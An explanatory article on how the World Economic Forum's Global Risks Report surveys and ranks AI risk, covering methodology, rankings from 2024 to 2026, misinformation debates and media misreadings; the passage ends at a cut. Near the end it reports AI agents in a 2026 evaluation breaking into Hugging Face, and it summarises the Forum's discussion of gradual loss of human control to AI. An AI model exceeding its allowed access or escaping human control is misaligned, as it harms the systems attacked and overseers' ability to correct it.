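# AI in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report

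## What the Global Risks Report is and how its survey ranks risks

The World Economic Forum publishes the Global Risks Report each year, shortly before its best-known meeting, held in Davos in January. The Forum is a foundation near Geneva that brings business executives together with politicians, officials and academics. The report centers on a ranking of about 33 dangers, including war, inflation, floods and AI. The Forum computes the ranking from a survey of people it describes as leaders and experts.

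The Forum published the 21st edition, *The Global Risks Report 2026*, on 14 January 2026. It is meant for decision-makers who have to balance current crises against longer-term priorities. In the preface, Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum, writes that the report provides "a range of potential futures with a view to prevention and management", not predictions.

The insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan and Zurich Insurance Group used to help the World Economic Forum produce the report. The Forum described its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) as a collaboration with both. In *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), it called itself the sole producer and thanked the two firms for their work on previous editions, and the 2026 edition carries a similar notice. Some ties remain, as Peter Giger of Zurich and Erick Gustafson of Marsh both sit on the Advisory Board that the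 Forum lists for 2026.

The Forum defines a "global risk" as the possibility of an event or condition that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The definition does not specify how large a proportion is significant. The *Global Risks Report 2022* set a lower bar, requiring only a significant negative impact on several countries or industries. The 2026 edition also has a short list of "structural forces", long-term shifts that are not risks themselves but can change how fast and how far risks spread. Technological acceleration is one of them. Progress in AI itself therefore belongs among the forces, and respondents rate the harm that may result from it.

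### The 2025–2026 survey

The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). The latest round ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025, so the rankings published in January 2026 reflect opinions from nearly four months earlier.

The World Economic Forum draws survey respondents from its own network, so they are not a random sample of experts. For the 2022 edition, it surveyed its own communities, people whom its Advisory Board knew through work, and those belonging to the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. It thanks the same institute for support with the latest survey. The Forum does not say how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate.

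The World Economic Forum received 1,564 survey responses and used 1,302 of them, discarding about one in six. It kept a response only if the person spent at least two minutes on the survey and answered at least one question beyond the demographic ones. It also used browser cookies to filter out repeat submissions, and it removed partial responses whose IP number and demographic answers matched those of a completed one. These filters catch duplicates and people who click straight through, but a response with a single non-demographic answer could still count. The sample is considerably larger than the previous one, for which the Forum kept 909 of 1,112 responses.

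| Characteristic | Make-up of the 2025–2026 sample |
|---|---|
| Region | Europe 37.3%, Northern America 19.1%, Latin America and the Caribbean 9.8%, Southern Asia 6.9%, South-eastern Asia 6.5%, Eastern Asia 6.1%, Sub-Saharan Africa 5.6%, Middle East and Northern Africa 4.9%, Oceania 4.5% |
| Sector | Business 38%, academia 24%, civil society 13%, government 10%, international organizations 10%, other 5% |
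| Sex | Male 59.9%, female 40.1%, other 0.1% |
| Age | Under 30 11%, 30–39 12%, 40–49 25%, 50–59 30%, 60–69 16%, 70 and over 6% |

(The regional shares, as the Forum prints them, add up to slightly more than 100%.)

More than half of the survey's 1,302 respondents come from Europe and Northern America, and about 80 come from Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight in the global rankings and does not adjust for population, so the rankings lean towards the views of Europeans and North Americans, and of people over 50, who make up about half the sample. The Forum also asks respondents for their area of expertise, but its published profile of the sample has no breakdown by expertise, so readers cannot tell how many respondents know much about AI.

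### How answers become rankings

The questionnaire has six sections, and three of its questions affect where AI ranks. Some sections cover the general outlook for the world or the best ways to reduce risk, and these have little effect on AI's ranking.

For the current-year ranking, respondents choose one risk from the full list of 33 as the "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", and the Forum ranks the risks by how many respondents chose each. Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) came first with 18%, and state-based armed conflict second with 14%. Twenty-three of the 33 risks were each chosen by 2% of respondents or less, which is about 30 people at most, so a handful of responses can move a risk several places in the lower part of the list. The World Economic Forum notes that, until the 2025 edition, respondents could choose up to five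 risks from a separate list of 20. Current-year rankings from before that change are not comparable with later ones.

For the severity ratings, respondents estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Anyone who completes the section gives 66 ratings. Severity is meant to cover the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. Respondents no longer rate probability separately, as they did in some older editions. The severity score for each risk and period is the simple average of the ratings given, and the Forum sorts the risks by this score to produce the two-year and ten-year rankings.

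These averages are close together. The Forum's chart of all 33 risks covers at most about three of the scale's six points for either period, so neighbours in the ranking are on average about a tenth of a point apart or less. A gap that size would close if one respondent in ten had rated the lower-ranked risk a single point higher.

A risk's rank, unlike its score, also depends on how the other 32 risks score. Pollution dropped from sixth to ninth in the two-year ranking between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Readers can't tell from the ranks alone whether people became less worried about pollution or more worried about other things, but the Forum also reports that the two-year severity scores of all the environmental risks, including pollution, fell.

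For the remaining question, each respondent sees ten risks, drawn at random from the 33, and names up to five others that each of the ten would be likely to trigger. The Forum draws a network map from the answers. The size of a risk's circle reflects all the links respondents gave it, both as cause and as consequence, so a large circle does not show which role is more common. The lines reflect how often respondents named a risk as a consequence, and the map omits links that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running, with economic downturn close behind.

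Some respondents dropped out during the survey. All 1,302 picked one risk for the current-year ranking, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk for at least one period, and 934 answered the question on consequences. So at least 197 people who contributed to the current-year ranking did not contribute to the severity scores. At most 1,105 people rated any particular risk, because that figure includes people who rated only one. The Forum does not publish the number who rated AI.

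The example below uses invented figures to show how a tally differs from an average. Ten people consider three risks. Each person picks the risk they think is most likely to cause a crisis in the coming year, and rates the severity of all three over two years.

| Invented risk | Picks | Invented ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | five people give 6, five give 2 | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | all ten give 5 | 5.0 |
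| C | 2 | all ten give 6 | 6.0 |

Risk A ranks first in the tally and last on the average. The tally counts only first choices, so it leaves out the low scores that half the group gave Risk A. The average gives those five 2s the same weight as the five 6s. The opposite happens with Risk C, which everybody takes seriously but hardly anybody puts first.

The two questions are also about different things, so one person can give both answers without contradiction. Someone may think a crisis over A is nearly certain this year and still expect it to do less damage than C. In the real survey, too, some risks rank differently in the two lists. Pollution, with about 1% of the picks, came 24th in the current-year ranking but ninth in the two-year ranking. Economic downturn came sixth and 11th, respectively. AI's two rankings are much further apart than those of either risk.

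### What falls under the AI item

The Forum defines the AI risk that respondents rate very broadly. The appendix to the 2026 edition defines "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as "Intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The definition includes generative AI, which produces text, images or video, but lists no examples of harm. A respondent thinking of biased hiring software and another thinking of a system that escapes human control would both be rating the same item.

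"Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" has almost the same wording, but it refers to frontier technologies instead of AI and gives brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering and quantum computing as examples.

The Global Risks Report defines "Misinformation and disinformation" as persistent "false information (deliberate or otherwise) widely spread through media networks" that significantly shifts public opinion "towards distrust in facts and authority". This includes imposter, manipulated and fabricated content. The definition does not mention AI, but it covers false information produced with any tool.

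The items overlap because the Forum defines the AI item by the cause of the harm and the misinformation item by the harm itself. Faked videos from a generative model belong under both if they spread widely enough to turn voters against the electoral authorities. A pathogen engineered with the help of an AI system would be a negative consequence of AI and, because it involves biotechnology, would also belong under frontier technologies. Once released, it would also fall under "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards". Ransomware written with AI fits the definition of "Cyber insecurity", and the item on unemployment lists displacement due to automation among its examples.

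The literal wording of the AI item covers all of these cases, but respondents may not have read it that way. The Forum suggests that some may see harm from AI as "a segment of other more current risks", such as armed conflict or misinformation.

Overlap between risks affects the current-year ranking more than the severity ratings. A respondent worried about faked videos can give both AI and misinformation a 7 for severity, but can pick only one risk for the current-year ranking, so overlapping risks take votes from each other. AI can therefore get a low count in that ranking even when respondents worry about it a good deal but pick a related risk, such as misinformation.

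What an item covers can also change between editions. For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum renamed "Cyber insecurity" as "Cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime to an economic item about crime. A year later, it restored the old name and returned cybercrime to the cyber definition. The Forum says the fundamental concept of each risk has stayed "broadly consistent" across editions, which is fair for most of the list but somewhat overstates the consistency of this item.

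### Survey results and narrative chapters

The first chapter of the 2026 edition presents the survey rankings with commentary, and the second contains six essays on themes the Forum selected. One essay covers quantum technologies, and another, "AI at large", covers how AI might affect labour markets, societies and global security over the next decade.

Mark Elsner, the Forum's head of global risks, led the small staff team that developed the report. The team drew on 161 contributors through private interviews and thematic workshops, which ran from May to November 2025, starting before the survey opened and ending after it closed. The contributors included a group of chief risk officers and the Advisory Board, whose members include the historian Niall Ferguson and the technology analyst Azeem Azhar. The Forum lists people from BlackRock, Nestlé, Aramco and several United Nations agencies in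 the chief risk officers' group.

The essay themes do not simply follow the survey rankings. Quantum technologies received their own essay even though "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" ranked last of the 33 risks over two years and 25th over ten. The essays also cover worst cases by design. When journalists write that the Global Risks Report "warns" of something AI might do, the warning may come from over a thousand survey responses or from a scenario that a few staff members wrote after talking to experts. The source is worth checking, because a scenario in "AI at large" is not evidence that respondents had that scenario in mind when they rated AI.

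The report also includes results from the Executive Opinion Survey. Between March and June 2025, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks, from a list of 34, that they thought most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. As Marsh explains in *Global Risks for Business*, this survey complements the GRPS by showing local concerns, and its answers do not affect the global rankings.

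## AI in the report up to 2024, when misinformation was ranked first

### AI and false information in earlier editions

The World Economic Forum wrote about false information online ten years before it gave AI its own item in the survey. The 2013 edition had a section on "digital wildfires", meaning false or misleading posts that spread through social media and do damage before anyone can correct them. During Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, for example, an anonymous Twitter user falsely wrote that three feet of water had flooded the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and CNN repeated it. The Forum thought such rumours were most dangerous at moments of high tension, or among like-minded people who resist correction. It also said that legal limits on anonymity and free speech might help but could do harm, a concern it raised again in 2024.

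The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* devoted a page to AI, under the heading "rise of the machines". The Forum thought it unlikely that advanced AI would suddenly become conscious and malicious. Drawing on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, it said the main problem was the goals that people give to machines. If a system smarter than humans had goals slightly different from the ones its inventors intended, people might be unable to stop it from using every available resource to pursue those goals. The page also covered nearer-term problems, such as permanent unemployment and weapons that choose their own targets. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge highlighted another passage from that edition, in which the Forum wrote that some risks from fields such as AI and synthetic biology "could be existential".

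For the 2017 edition, the Forum added survey questions on 12 emerging technologies. Respondents were optimistic overall, according to the Forum's *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (2017). Their average score was 5.6 for benefits, which the Forum equates to a likelihood of 55% to 75%, and 3.8 for negative consequences, or 25% to 45%. The Forum's press release, *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017), reported that AI and robotics had the greatest potential benefits of the 12, the greatest potential negative effects and the greatest need for better governance. The questions compared technologies only with each other, not with other risks such as war or extreme weather.

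*The Global Risks Report 2017* also had a chapter on AI, which called superintelligent systems "for now, only a theoretical threat". Russell contributed a page on a possible safeguard. Engineers would give a machine the objective of satisfying human goals without specifying them, so it would have to learn them by observing people. A machine that is unsure what people want might also let them switch it off.

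By the 2023 edition, AI was only one example within a broader survey item, "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and the metaverse. That item ranked last of 32 risks over two years and 18th over ten, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023). "Misinformation and disinformation", which the World Economic Forum had just added to the list, ranked 16th over two years and 11th over ten. Respondents answered in September and early October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so the 2024 edition was the first to draw on a survey taken after that release.

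### The 2024 results

The Forum ran that survey from 4 September to 9 October 2023 and kept 1,490 of the 1,852 responses it received. The list had grown to 34 risks, seven of them new, including "Censorship and surveillance" and "Critical change to Earth systems". According to Appendix B, the Forum split "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" out from "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", and the AI item was not among the seven new risks.

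| Survey item | 2023, two years | 2023, ten years | 2024, two years | 2024, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 16th | 11th | 1st | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | no separate item | no separate item | 29th | 6th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 32nd (including AI) | 18th (including AI) | 34th | 24th |

After the split, frontier technologies stayed last in the two-year ranking and dropped six places in the ten-year ranking, while AI ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. AI may have accounted for most of the earlier concern about frontier technologies, or concern about AI may have grown in the year of ChatGPT; the ranks fit both explanations. The difference between AI's two ranks is easier to interpret because the same people rated the same item for both periods. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks higher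 over ten years because of the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks as AI spreads through economies and political systems.

Misinformation ranked first in the two-year outlook, with an average severity of 4.7 out of 7. Interstate armed conflict, in fifth place, averaged 4.2. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), 31% of respondents gave misinformation a 6 or 7 and 24% gave it a 3 or less, so opinion was fairly divided even about the top risk. No single sector was responsible for the result. Of the five sectors for which the Forum gives separate rankings, three put misinformation first and two put it second, behind extreme weather.

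The Executive Opinion Survey asked business leaders about risks to their own countries. Of 36 risks, misinformation ranked first in India but sixth in the United States, 11th in the United Kingdom and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. All six countries had elections coming up. These answers don't contradict the global ranking, but they suggest that many executives saw misinformation as less pressing at home.

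### Two survey items, one headline

AI did appear next to misinformation in the current-year ranking, which still used the separate list of 20 risks. Respondents could choose up to five. Extreme weather came first, chosen by 66%, and "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second, chosen by 53%. Many of those who chose the AI risk may have worried more about another risk they chose.

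The wording of the list also makes the 53% hard to interpret. The AI version was the only option for false information, so someone worried about lies told by politicians or television hosts had to choose it or write in an answer. It was also the only option that named AI, so a respondent worried about AI in weapons had the same choice.

The name of the risk ranked first over two years does not mention AI, but some news reports added AI to it. The Independent's *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says* opens by calling false information "supercharged" with AI the top immediate risk to the global economy, and gives the risk's actual name only further down. China Daily's *WEF highlights misinformation threat* (2024) describes misinformation "driven by artificial intelligence" as the biggest short-term risk to the global economy. Both stories mention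 only the economy, though the severity ratings cover more than that. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks* is more careful. It uses the survey's own name for the risk and notes that misinformation had been outside both top tens the year before.

The World Economic Forum's press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), made the mistake easy. Its headline includes "Disinformation Tops Global Risks 2024", and a few paragraphs later it lists "AI-driven misinformation and disinformation" among the concerns that dominated the outlook for 2024. The second phrase fits the current-year ranking, where AI-generated misinformation came second, but a journalist reading quickly would naturally have taken both phrases to refer to the same result.

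### The Forum's argument about elections, unrest and censorship

The World Economic Forum made AI central to its commentary on the top-ranked risk, which gave journalists another reason to mention AI. The Forum argued that anyone could now use AI models to clone a voice or build a counterfeit website, which used to take specialist skills. Nearly three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, and the Forum expected campaigns of false content to overwhelm social media companies. It also expected false content to become more personal and to move to messaging services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot easily see it. It thought labels would help only a little, because a video marked as fake can still make people angry.

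If enough voters believe that fakes swung an election, they may reject the winner, and the Forum thought the resulting unrest could range from protests to terrorism. Where people already distrust the government and the media, merely suggesting that a genuine recording is fabricated may cause some of the same political damage. Respondents saw misinformation and societal polarization as the most strongly connected pair of risks on the list.

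The argument ends with censorship. Governments that act too slowly let falsehoods spread, but a government with the power to decide what is true can use it against journalists and opponents. The Forum pointed out that people in Belarus and Nicaragua had gone to prison for what they wrote online, and that Twitter and YouTube had agreed in January 2023 to remove links to a BBC documentary in India. These events had already happened, whereas most of the electoral argument was a forecast of what "could" or "may" happen. False content can bring down a government only if it reaches voters, convinces them, and changes how enough of them act. The Forum had good evidence that fakes were becoming easier to make, but offered much less for these later steps.

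### "AI in charge"

The 2024 edition includes an essay on the ten-year outlook for AI, titled "AI in charge". It is mostly about the companies and governments that control AI. The essay only briefly mentions the possibility that people lose control of AI, which had been central to the 2015 page. One such mention is a sentence on self-improving models that are "handed increasing control over the physical world".

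The World Economic Forum first discussed market concentration. A few companies and countries dominate the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to the large models on which other products are built. If banks and public services all rely on the same few models, or on one cloud provider, a single weakness could disable many of them at once. Governments may not fix this, because those that see AI as a matter of national security have reasons to support their strongest firms. The Forum noted that a licensing system could improve oversight but also protect those firms from new competitors. As an example of what could go wrong, it described how data from a fitness tracker could help doctors diagnose illness early, but could also be used by insurers to discriminate and by employers to monitor staff.

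The Forum expected unequal access to AI to leave poorer countries without many of the gains in medicine, education and productivity, and less able to withstand misuse. It also expected the leaders' advantage to grow, because they could use existing AI to build the next generation. It thought some other countries could bargain for better access, for instance Chile and Indonesia with their critical minerals, and Norway and Singapore with their capital.

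The essay's most specific argument is about military use of AI. States often send each other signals that both sides understand, such as flying fighter jets close to a rival's airspace. An AI system that did not know these unwritten rules might treat the flight as an attack and start a war. AI is attractive for nuclear weapons because it can decide faster than people can, but that speed also leaves less time to notice a mistake. A state might also fear that a rival's AI could find and destroy the state's retaliatory weapons, and such a system would be almost impossible to detect during development. The Forum considered the combination of AI and nuclear weapons the most severe risk in the essay, with "potentially existential consequences".

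Respondents had broader concerns about AI. The Forum asked anyone who gave a risk the maximum score of 7 what worried them about it. The main concerns it reports for AI, which probably come from this question, include misinformation, job losses, crime, bias, weapons and artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn any task a human can. Some respondents were evidently thinking of false information when they rated AI, so the fifth and sixth places in the ten-year ranking partly reflect the same worry.

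### The dispute over first place

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, was among the critics who thought misinformation did not belong at the top, whether the word is defined narrowly or broadly. If it means outright fabrication, such as invented news stories, research suggests that most people see little of it, and that those who see a lot mostly already hold views that match it. If it also covers selective or slanted claims, it is everywhere, including in respectable newspapers, but it is neither new nor easy to separate from ordinary politics. In *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease* (2023), Williams argued that people turn to false stories largely because they already distrust institutions.

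The Forum's definition complicates this objection, because it covers only false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way". Respondents were therefore rating how bad it would be if false information had that effect. Evidence that most falsehoods fail suggests that this outcome is less likely, but not that it would be less severe. This evidence counts more against the Forum's commentary, which predicted that false information would spread and do harm.

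In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, published in October 2023, the month the survey closed, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that three reasons for fearing generative AI were overblown. AI can produce more falsehoods, but demand limits how many of them people read, and the supply already exceeded that demand. It can make fakes more realistic, but crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. It can also tailor messages to individuals, but the evidence at the time suggested that tailoring adds little, and a tailored message still has to reach its target. Their argument bears on the 53% for AI-generated misinformation and on the headlines, but someone could accept it and still rank misinformation first because of what politicians say without AI.

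The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues defended the concern in *Nature*, in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). They replied to the point about definitions with clear cases: the Holocaust happened, Covid-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, and there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers can identify denials of these facts as false without settling every borderline case. The election example also shows harm, since the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 were acting on a false claim about the result. This is strong evidence against the view that misinformation is harmless, and it doesn't depend on AI. It is weaker support for ranking misinformation first, which would require it to be worse than war or extreme weather over the same two years.

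The 2024 elections tested the Forum's prediction about AI fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, taken from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. Half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the rest could have produced similar content without AI at modest cost. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, found 16 viral AI fakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

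These counts include only detected fakes and leave out any harm from politicians dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Even so, they are good evidence that the flood of AI fakes the Forum expected in 2024 did not happen. They are much weaker evidence about false information in general, which respondents had ranked first.

More recent experiments on whether AI can change minds make the sceptics' third argument look weaker than it did in 2023. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject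 came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

The two experiments suggest that AI can be very persuasive when people argue with it, and much less so when it works its views into conversations about other subjects. That supports some of the Forum's concern about personalized influence, provided that a campaign can get voters to argue with an AI. Neither result depends on the AI saying anything false, so persuasive AI could sway an election without adding to misinformation as the survey defines it.

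## How AI's rank moved in the 2025 and 2026 editions

In the 2025 edition, the AI item slipped from 29th to 31st of 33 risks in the two-year ranking, while misinformation stayed first. Respondents answered that survey in September and October 2024, late in a year of what the World Economic Forum calls "super elections". Only natural disasters unrelated to weather, such as earthquakes, and harm from other frontier technologies ranked lower than AI. The Forum responded to AI's low rank by warning readers against complacency and pointing out that companies and individuals had spent the year experimenting with AI tools. But it didn't give AI its own essay that year, and covered it in essays on polarization and biotechnology.

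| Edition | Risks on the list | AI, two years | AI, ten years | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

Misinformation lost first place in the two-year ranking in 2026 because geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first, after a year of uncertainty over trade policy. In the ten-year ranking, misinformation rose one place. The ranks therefore give little reason to think respondents had stopped worrying about false information.

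### From 30th to fifth

In its press release for the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum wrote that AI had "the starkest trajectory", "climbing" from 30th place over two years to fifth over ten. Both ranks come from a single survey and differ only in the period they cover, so they do not show a change in opinion over time, although the wording suggests one.

AI ranked higher over ten years than over two in all three editions, by 23 places in 2024 and by 25 in both 2025 and 2026. Biodiversity loss had a nearly as large gap of 24 places in 2026, ranking 26th over two years and second over ten.

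AI rose one place in both the two-year and ten-year rankings between the 2025 and 2026 editions. In the ten-year ranking, natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which moved misinformation and AI up one place each. In the two-year ranking, AI overtook only "Decline in health and well-being". Both rises could have happened without any increase in AI's severity score.

The Forum nevertheless put "AI anxiety soars" among the bullet points at the top of its press release. The severity rankings don't support this as a description of the past year, but the current-year ranking gives it some support. AI rose from 13th for 2025 to eighth for 2026, and the Forum had asked the same question both times. FM magazine's *Misinformation seen as a growing global risk* gives AI's share for 2025 as 2%, compared with 4% for 2026. (The magazine describes the 2% as the people who expected AI to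 have adverse outcomes in 2025. They were in fact the people who chose AI as the single likeliest cause of a global crisis, which is a much stronger view.)

"Soars" is a strong word for a rise from 2% to 4% of the sample, since 4% is only about 50 people. The percentages are also rounded, so the real increase could be as small as from just under 2.5% to 3.5%. The make-up of the sample changed too. According to the World Economic Forum, 17% of respondents in the 2025 edition worked in government and 19% in academia, compared with 10% and 24% a year later. Still, more people probably did see AI as an immediate danger, and the United Nations reported a sharp rise in concern about AI and frontier technologies in its own 2026 survey.

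Journalists can easily confuse the Forum's comparisons. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict both rose eight places in a year, but armed conflict fell from first to second in the current-year ranking and from third to fifth in the two-year ranking.

### Eighth, 30th and fifth in the same survey

AI ranked eighth among risks for 2026, 30th over two years and fifth over ten years. The first two ranks are the hardest to reconcile because 2026 falls within the two-year period.

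The two rankings are based on different questions, and the Forum counts votes for one and takes an average for the other. Geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict took almost a third of the votes for 2026, and most other risks received so few that AI placed eighth with 4%. The other 96% of respondents chose something else, and the tally doesn't include their views on AI.

Only about 9% of those who rated AI over the two-year horizon gave it a 6 or 7, according to the World Economic Forum's published distribution of scores. The average was 3.50, below the scale's midpoint of 4. The people who expected an AI crisis in 2026 may well have been among that 9%, but they were too few to raise the average much.

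When rating risks over the next ten years, about 51% of respondents gave AI a 6 or 7. Its average score was 5.28, up 1.78 points from the two-year rating, one of the largest increases in the survey. Respondents scored nearly every risk higher over ten years than over two, so AI could move up the list only by gaining more than the risks ranked near it. Because the scores are so close together, its increase was enough to move it past 25 other risks.

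The World Economic Forum suggests that the two-year rank may be low because respondents see harm from AI as "still relatively distant", or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

If respondents expect AI's harms to be mostly years away, that would explain well why AI ranks higher over ten years than over two. It also fits the answers to a separate question about technology in general, where 32% expected a calm or stable outlook over two years but only 18% did over ten. Overlap with other risks explains the difference less well, because a respondent who counts AI fakes as misinformation for the next two years could do the same for the next ten, and AI would then score low in both periods. Overlap could explain the difference only if respondents expect AI to cause new kinds of harm later that no other risk covers as well.

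Some evidence suggests that respondents connect AI with more immediate risks. When the Forum asked which risks trigger others, misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the risks respondents linked most closely to AI, and these ranked second and sixth in the two-year ranking. But the Forum doesn't describe asking respondents why they gave a risk a low score, so both explanations are its own interpretation of the ranks.

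The survey closed on 22 September 2025, before events that make harm from AI look less distant. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). By September, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning in a joint letter that cyberattacks would become "more widespread and sophisticated" within months (World Economic Forum, *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news*, 2026).

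These events are evidence against the view that AI harm is many years away. Ranking AI 30th could still have been reasonable, because severity in this survey means damage on a global scale, and the break-in came nowhere near that. Also, a respondent who had foreseen these events might have expressed that worry by giving cyber insecurity a high score.

### Why 53% and 7% are not comparable

In the 2024 edition, 53% of respondents chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as a likely cause of crisis in the coming year. In the 2026 edition, 7% chose "Misinformation and disinformation". A reader comparing these figures might conclude that the worry had almost disappeared.

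Most of the drop from 53% to 7% could come from the format of the question. Respondents could choose up to five of 20 risks for the 2024 edition, but only one of 33 for the 2026 edition. If everyone picked at random and used all their choices, each risk would get 25% in the 2024 format and about 3% in the 2026 format. The actual figures are both a little more than twice those levels. This comparison is rough, since some people may have used fewer than five choices.

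Extreme weather helps show the effect of the Forum's changed question in the 2025 edition. The share of respondents choosing it fell from 66% in the 2024 edition to 14% in the 2025 edition, but it stayed second in the two-year ranking, so respondents had hardly lost interest in it.

The label also changed, from false information made with AI (53%) to false information of every kind (7%). AI now has its own entry on the current-year list too, so a respondent worried about AI fakes might choose either item but can't choose both. The 2025 and 2026 results are comparable with each other, and between them misinformation moved only from fourth to fifth.

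### Executives' views of their own countries

Business leaders in some countries were more worried about AI than its 30th place suggests. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 Executive Opinion Survey, AI ranked first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and in the top five in 20 of the 116 economies. It ranked second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia, and fourth in the United States. Concern was highest in South-eastern Asia, where AI was also in the top five in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. It was not in the top five in the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, and the Forum lists no result for mainland China.

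These results also cover the next two years, but they can differ from those of the GRPS without contradicting them. The Forum ranks risks by tallying the executives' answers, so a worried minority can raise AI's rank, as in the current-year ranking. Each executive was also thinking about one country, where AI might threaten an important industry or a large group of workers without causing a global crisis. AI didn't make the top five in 96 of the 116 economies.

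Results for single countries warrant some caution because the survey averages about 95 respondents per economy, from a total of just over 11,000, and opinions can change quickly. Executives in Azerbaijan ranked AI first in the 2024 survey, reported in the 2025 edition, but a year later it was no longer in their top five.

### "AI at large"

The 2026 edition again has an essay about AI over the next ten years. "AI at large" begins with jobs, citing one estimate that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs and displace 92 million by 2030, and a much gloomier one that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years.

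The Forum then describes a pessimistic scenario. Governments hold back from regulating AI because they are competing with each other, and companies use it to replace workers instead of helping them do more. New jobs appear only long after the old ones have gone. Highly skilled workers and owners of capital receive most of the gains, while everyone else has less to spend, which could cause a downturn even as productivity rises. Governments with large debts can't afford much of a response. The result would be a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which some people keep getting richer and others poorer. The Forum expects a stronger political reaction when managers and professionals lose their jobs, because they have more access to the media and expect more security. It imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work.

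The essay next discusses people's sense of purpose. A universal basic income could replace lost wages, but the Forum doubts that it could replace the identity and belonging that people get from work. It cites research linking unemployment with depression and anxiety, even in countries with welfare states. It also worries that people who rely on AI for thinking and company will lose skills and become lonelier, and that fakes will become so common that politicians can dismiss any genuine scandal as fake.

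In the same part of the essay, the Forum calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It describes a gradual process in which companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI agents, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state. This wouldn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities. AI systems that help to develop their successors would add to the danger, because the companies in charge might stop understanding how the new systems work.

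The Forum's concerns about military AI include mistakes as well as misuse. An AI system could misread a missile test as an attack and trigger a response from the other side's AI before any leader could intervene. Keeping people involved offers only limited protection, according to the Forum, because an enemy could fool them with forged orders or fake battlefield footage, and people under pressure may trust a machine too readily. The Forum also expects AI to help small groups design biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

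Military escalation was already central to the 2024 essay, "AI in charge", but much else has changed. In 2024, the Forum was mainly interested in who owned and controlled AI. In 2026, it writes more about how AI could affect people's work and sense of purpose. It still discusses unequal access, noting that 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, three times the share in Sub-Saharan Africa. It gives little attention to the dominance of a few AI companies, which had its own discussion in 2024.

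Coverage of loss of control has grown from a few passing remarks to two paragraphs, which is still a small part of the essay for something the Forum considers the ultimate threat. The essay's recommendations are mostly about retraining, social protection and closer monitoring of the labour market. The recommendation closest to addressing loss of control is that governments agree on minimum safety standards, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. According to the essay, this would take the kind of cooperation countries use to safeguard nuclear and biological weapons.

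## Criticism of the survey method

### Severity without likelihood

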